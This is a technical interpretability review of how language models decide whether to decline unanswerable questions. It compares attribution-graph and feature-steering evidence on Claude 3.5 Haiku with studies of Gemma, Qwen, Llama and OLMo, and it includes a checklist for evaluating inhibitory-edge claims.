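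The reappearance of a suppressed behaviour is much better evidence. If turning an inhibitor down brings back a particular apology, and turning down random features produces only garbled text, general disruption is an unlikely explanation. A researcher who turns the inhibitor up should name in advance the answer that will replace the apology, and check that the target feature's activation falls more than that of other similarly active features.

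The controls for an inhibitory edge should be random sets of features that match the real set in number, layers and the size of the change they make to the residual stream. Size has to be matched separately because a change of twenty times a feature's activation is much larger for a strongly active feature than for a weak one. The random sets should also get the same choice of ranges and strengths as the real one. If the real set were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect one time in four with three random sets, and one time in 20 with 19.

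### A checklist for a published inhibitory edge

- Does the graph come from unclamped, signed edges, and is the edge large compared with the target's other inputs?
- Did the researchers measure an effect beyond the target, where constrained patching did not force the result?
- If the claim is that the source silenced the target, did setting the source to zero activate the target, or did that take a negative multiple?
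- If the target stayed silent, did they check its input and its other inhibitors?
- Does the effect grow steadily with strength, starting near the features' natural activations?
- Does it appear with attention frozen, and does it still affect the output with attention free?
- Did random features, matched in number, layer and size of change, have a much smaller effect after the same search over settings?
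- Did a specific behaviour that the researchers had predicted appear, or did the original answer merely disappear?

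## Whether declining to answer is the default in other models

Language models differ widely in how often they decline questions they can't answer, and a single model may decline almost every question of one kind but guess at those of another. A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model shares Haiku's circuit, because declining could be on by default, as it seems to be in Haiku for questions about people, or off by default and triggered by specific cues, such as an unfamiliar name or a recent date. To tell which, a researcher has to remove the cues and see whether the model still declines.

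Three studies provide most of the evidence. None of them uses CLT attribution graphs, so they can test whether other models decline to answer by default, but not whether those models have the individual edges that Anthropic found in Haiku.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track whether a model knows a person or thing. They had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on one group but rarely on the other, across all four types. The top feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan", and the top feature for unknown entities on the misspelling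 "Michael Joordan".

To test the effect on refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 (2B) 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of them. Turning up the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although in one example it made Gemma invent a birth date for a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. Gemma 2 (9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) showed similar but weaker effects.

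In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature strongly excites refusal. If Gemma worked like Haiku, where a familiar name inhibits refusal, we would expect the known-entity feature to have a strong effect. However, Gemma declined only some of the questions to begin with, so its refusal rate had less room to drop.

In a more direct test of the default, the researchers edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-entity feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. The Haiku study has no close equivalent, because it drove the unknown-name features to negative values instead of silencing them. If the conversation format alone had kept the refusal pathway on, Gemma should have kept declining. Declining in Gemma therefore looks more like a default-off pathway that unfamiliar names excite. However, the edit also removes anything that other features write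 in the same direction.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads in Gemma retrieve facts by attending to the last token of a name and copying information from it to the end of the prompt. Two of them, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the entity was known, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it. Unfamiliarity with a name therefore suppresses the answer in Gemma, unlike in Haiku, where familiarity suppresses the refusal. An attribution graph computed with frozen attention would omit this effect on the heads.

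### The same features at natural strength

Ferrando and colleagues turned their features up by about twice the size of the whole residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same two features matter at the levels they normally reach in Gemma 2 (2B). They paired each question about an unknown entity with one about a known entity, copied the feature's value from the first to the second, and measured how much of the natural difference in declining this reproduced:

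$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{refusal rate on known entities after copying} - \text{rate before}}{\text{rate on unknown entities} - \text{rate on known entities}}$$

Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the value raises the rate for known entities to 15%, the fraction is 5/50, or 0.1.

The actual fraction was small for both features. Refusals increased only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond its natural range. A separate refusal direction had an effect at natural values, so the method can detect such an effect.

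Gemma could still have a circuit like Haiku's. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value leaves the known-entity features active, and they might keep inhibiting the refusal. In Haiku, turning up the unknown-name features for Michael Jordan produced no refusal either. But the result means neither Gemma feature explains much of the behaviour alone. A larger group of features might, since Che and Li cite a replication on a Qwen model in which removing several features together increased hallucination.

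Another test used a broader signal, the average difference in the residual stream between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 (8B), copying the unknown-entity value was enough to produce much of the extra declining, but copying the known-entity value did little to stop it. In Gemma, copying the known-entity value worked better than copying the unknown-entity value. The two models seem to be arranged differently, even though the test and the kind of question were the same.

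### The commit-abstain margin

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that lacked the answer, or required a document the researchers had removed. None of these is quite like a question about an invented person.

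They measured each model's preference before it wrote anything. They collected the tokens with which models typically begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Unsure", into a set $\mathcal{A}$, and put the rest of the vocabulary into a set $\mathcal{C}$. The commit-abstain margin compares the highest logit in each set:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

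If the strongest answering token has a logit of 21 and the strongest abstaining token has 19, the margin is +2, which favours answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 (9B) to 41% for Gemma 3 (4B). It also favoured abstaining for about 32% of answerable questions. These figures suggest that the models separate the two kinds of question imperfectly, not that they all answer by default.

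The stronger evidence for a default to answer comes from splitting the margin into contributions from each attention head and MLP. Nguyen and colleagues added these up layer by layer and found that the total rose towards answering through the first 80% of the model's depth, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. The total for those questions dropped sharply only after that point. They conclude that models build up a commitment to answer early and correct it late, often by too little.

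That pattern doesn't settle which pathway is the default, because the running total counts only direct effects on the output. A "can't answer" feature could be active halfway through the model and act through MLPs near the end. Its effect on the total would then appear only in the last layers, whether or not it was on by default.

To find the components responsible, the researchers trained a gate on each head and MLP. The gates kept a median of 5.2% of components, which they labelled as promoting either commitment or abstention. They then multiplied the output of each group:

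| Components amplified (up to 3×) | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The 29.6% and the earlier 27% come from different experiments. At these strengths both groups behaved as labelled. At 10× and above, amplifying the commitment group nearly eliminated wrong refusals, but amplifying the abstention group left many wrong answers, even at 1,000×. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention signal can't guarantee an abstention by itself. They also explain that such large multiples dominate the residual stream, so the comparison describes behavior far outside the models' normal range.

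Removing the commitment-promoting group of components led to far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). This is puzzling because removing that group should have made models decline more.

The gating method probably explains this. It labels a component by the difference between its contributions to answerable and unanswerable questions, not by the sign of those contributions. For example, a component that adds −1 to the margin on answerable questions and −4 on unanswerable ones pushes the model toward abstaining on both, but the method labels it commitment-promoting because the difference is +3. Removing it would raise the margin on unanswerable questions by 4 and could make the model answer them. The commitment group therefore seems to include components that help the model abstain, so the labels are poor evidence about which pathway is on by default.

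### Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default to Haiku's. Kazei tested the model, with its reasoning mode turned off, on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts from before the training cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
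| Obscure facts from before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen never declined a question about the period before its cutoff, though it answered 156 of them incorrectly. All 147 refusals were on questions about the later period, nearly all of which include a year. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and that a cue about the cutoff triggers refusals. The questions are not perfectly divided by period, because 107 of the 488 later ones have answers dated before the cutoff given in the dataset's documentation.

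Kazei also found a feature that can start a refusal. Feature 2191, from a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, promotes "As", the first word of Qwen's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, turning this feature up before the first token changed the most likely opening to a refusal opening every time. The change to the residual stream was less than half the stream's own size, much smaller than the changes Ferrando and colleagues made.

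However, only about a third of the altered replies ended as refusals. In the others, Qwen opened with something like "As of 2024" and then answered. Forcing the opening word into the reply, without changing any activations, had the same success rate. Feature 2191 is also active on 49% of the wrong answers in the full set. It therefore controls how a reply begins more than whether Qwen declines.

Pushing the model away from refusing turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers. This is consistent with a model that answers by default, but Haiku also guessed a sport when researchers suppressed its "can't answer" features. The experiment can't show whether a model answers or declines by default, because suppressing a refusal leaves either kind of model few alternatives to answering.

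The choice of questions is a bigger problem for the contrast with Haiku. One obscure question asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen may be unable to name the winner, but the award is familiar. In Haiku, familiarity can inhibit a refusal even when the model lacks the answer, as with questions about Andrej Karpathy's papers, so Haiku might also answer many of these questions instead of declining. ConfabQA shows that Qwen rarely declines such questions, but Kazei did not look for features that inhibit a refusal. Asking Qwen about invented people would be a closer comparison.

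### How much depends on the question

Two benchmarks give some idea of how much the type of question matters. The questions in *PhantomBench* (2026) are about concepts that don't exist, and those in *KGHaluBench* (2026) are about real entities from a knowledge graph. Kazei also tested models on PopQA, whose questions cover entities from famous to obscure. The table combines these results with Kazei's for ConfabQA.

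| Questions | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ConfabQA, after the cutoff | Llama 3.2 (3B) | declined 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly |
| ConfabQA, after the cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B | declined 37% of those it failed to answer correctly |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 (3B) | declined 62.9% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | declined 1.7% |
| Nonexistent concepts | Llama 3.1 (8B) | hallucinated on 7.3% |
| Nonexistent concepts | Qwen 2.5 | hallucinated on 9.1% |
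| Nonexistent concepts | Gemma 3 | hallucinated on 73.3% |
| Knowledge-graph entities | Llama 3.1 (8B) | declined 31.2% |
| Knowledge-graph entities | Gemma 2 (9B) | declined 2.5% |

Llama declines readily in every row, so it is the best candidate for a default like Haiku's. Qwen3-1.7B almost never declined on PopQA, but Qwen 2.5 was nearly as cautious as Llama about nonexistent concepts. These are different generations, so question type can't be the only explanation for the difference, but the Qwen 2.5 result does make "Qwen answers by default" too broad a conclusion.

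How often models hallucinate also depends on how the question is worded. Across the six main models in *PhantomBench*, the hallucination rate was 33.4% when the question asked what a nonexistent concept means, which presupposes that the concept exists, and 16.2% when it asked whether the concept exists.

Kazei groups Gemma with Haiku as models that decline by default and cites Ferrando and colleagues for this. If anything, their results suggest that Gemma answers by default, since it refused far less often when it could no longer write in the unknown-entity feature's direction. When they asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "Yes". The 2.5% in the table also suggests that Gemma mostly answers, and in Kazei's own runs on PopQA and another set of general-knowledge questions, Gemma 2 (2B) refused five times or fewer.

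### Whether post-training sets the default

One explanation for these differences is post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues found some support for this: features from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model could change refusals in the chat model. They suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing ability to recognise entities. Post-training would then connect the recognition learned in pretraining to declining. Haiku's behaviour also fits, since it guessed a sport for Michael Batkin when the prompt lacked the conversation format.

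The best evidence about the training stage comes from a different behaviour, reporting injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 (27B) answers "No" by default. Using transcoder features, they found "gate" features that promote this "No" and earlier features that respond to the injected vector and inhibit the gates. As in Haiku, a negative response stays on until specific evidence inhibits it.

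The circuit is absent from the base model, which claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials where there was none. To find out when the default appears, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, false claims were still common. They fell to about zero after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. In further experiments, fine-tuning on the better replies alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the contrast within each pair caused the drop.

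The evidence on refusals is less direct. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. That matches Llama's high refusal rates. But Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 technical report as mentioning training data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucination, so Gemma 2 had some refusal training and still declined very little in *KGHaluBench*. If post-training sets the default, the amount or kind of refusal data must matter.

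Model size is a less likely explanation for the contrast between Llama and Qwen. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B) are similar in size and each described 38.8% of entities correctly, but Llama declined about twelve times as often as Gemma. Kazei also found little difference between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, although that comparison measured how well a probe predicts correct answers rather than how often the models decline.

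These comparisons change both the model family and the training recipe, as Kazei acknowledges, so differences in architecture or pretraining data could contribute to the results. A cleaner test would fine-tune one base model in several ways. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) partly does this by comparing fine-tuning methods on paired answerable and unanswerable questions. The resulting models differed in how precisely they refused, which is evidence that post-training affects behaviour. This doesn't show whether any method created a refusal pathway that is on until something inhibits it.

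### Attribution graphs of the same behaviour

Replications of attribution graphs in open models have mostly covered topics other than declining to answer. The examples in the joint post by Lindsey and colleagues include two-step facts, sentence structure, spelling and comparisons between years. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3 (4B). It compares the graphs' overall shape, such as path length, but not which features inhibit a refusal.

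The closest attempt is a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, which used circuit-tracer and per-layer transcoders on the Jordan and Batkin prompts. The experiment could not test the default because it used the base version of Gemma 2, which does not tend to decline. Adding the 4,697 features active only for Jordan to the Batkin prompt, at twice their strength, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. This is weak evidence of a specific circuit, since those features carry information about Jordan and basketball as well as familiarity. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 29 for the same number of random features.

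The post also reports 9.7 million inhibitory edges for Batkin and 6.8 million for Jordan, an increase of 43%. The Batkin prompt had 21% more active features, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so we would expect about 47% more edges of either sign. The higher count is therefore not evidence of more inhibition for unknown names.

For Claude models newer than 3.5 Haiku, *KGHaluBench* measures only behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the benchmark's questions. A default to decline could explain this, but so could features that respond to unfamiliar entities. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews how models abstain for lack of knowledge, and its example of a default refusal circuit is still the one from Haiku.

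GPT-OSS (20B) may be the best open model for a direct replication. It declined 55.9% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, and a cross-layer transcoder is available for it. A researcher could repeat the Jordan and Batkin comparison on it and check for negative edges from features for familiar names. However, GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before answering, so whether it declines may be determined well before the first word of its answer. Llama 3.2 (1B) avoids that problem and also has a cross-layer transcoder, but it would be suitable only if its chat version declines as readily as the 3B model.
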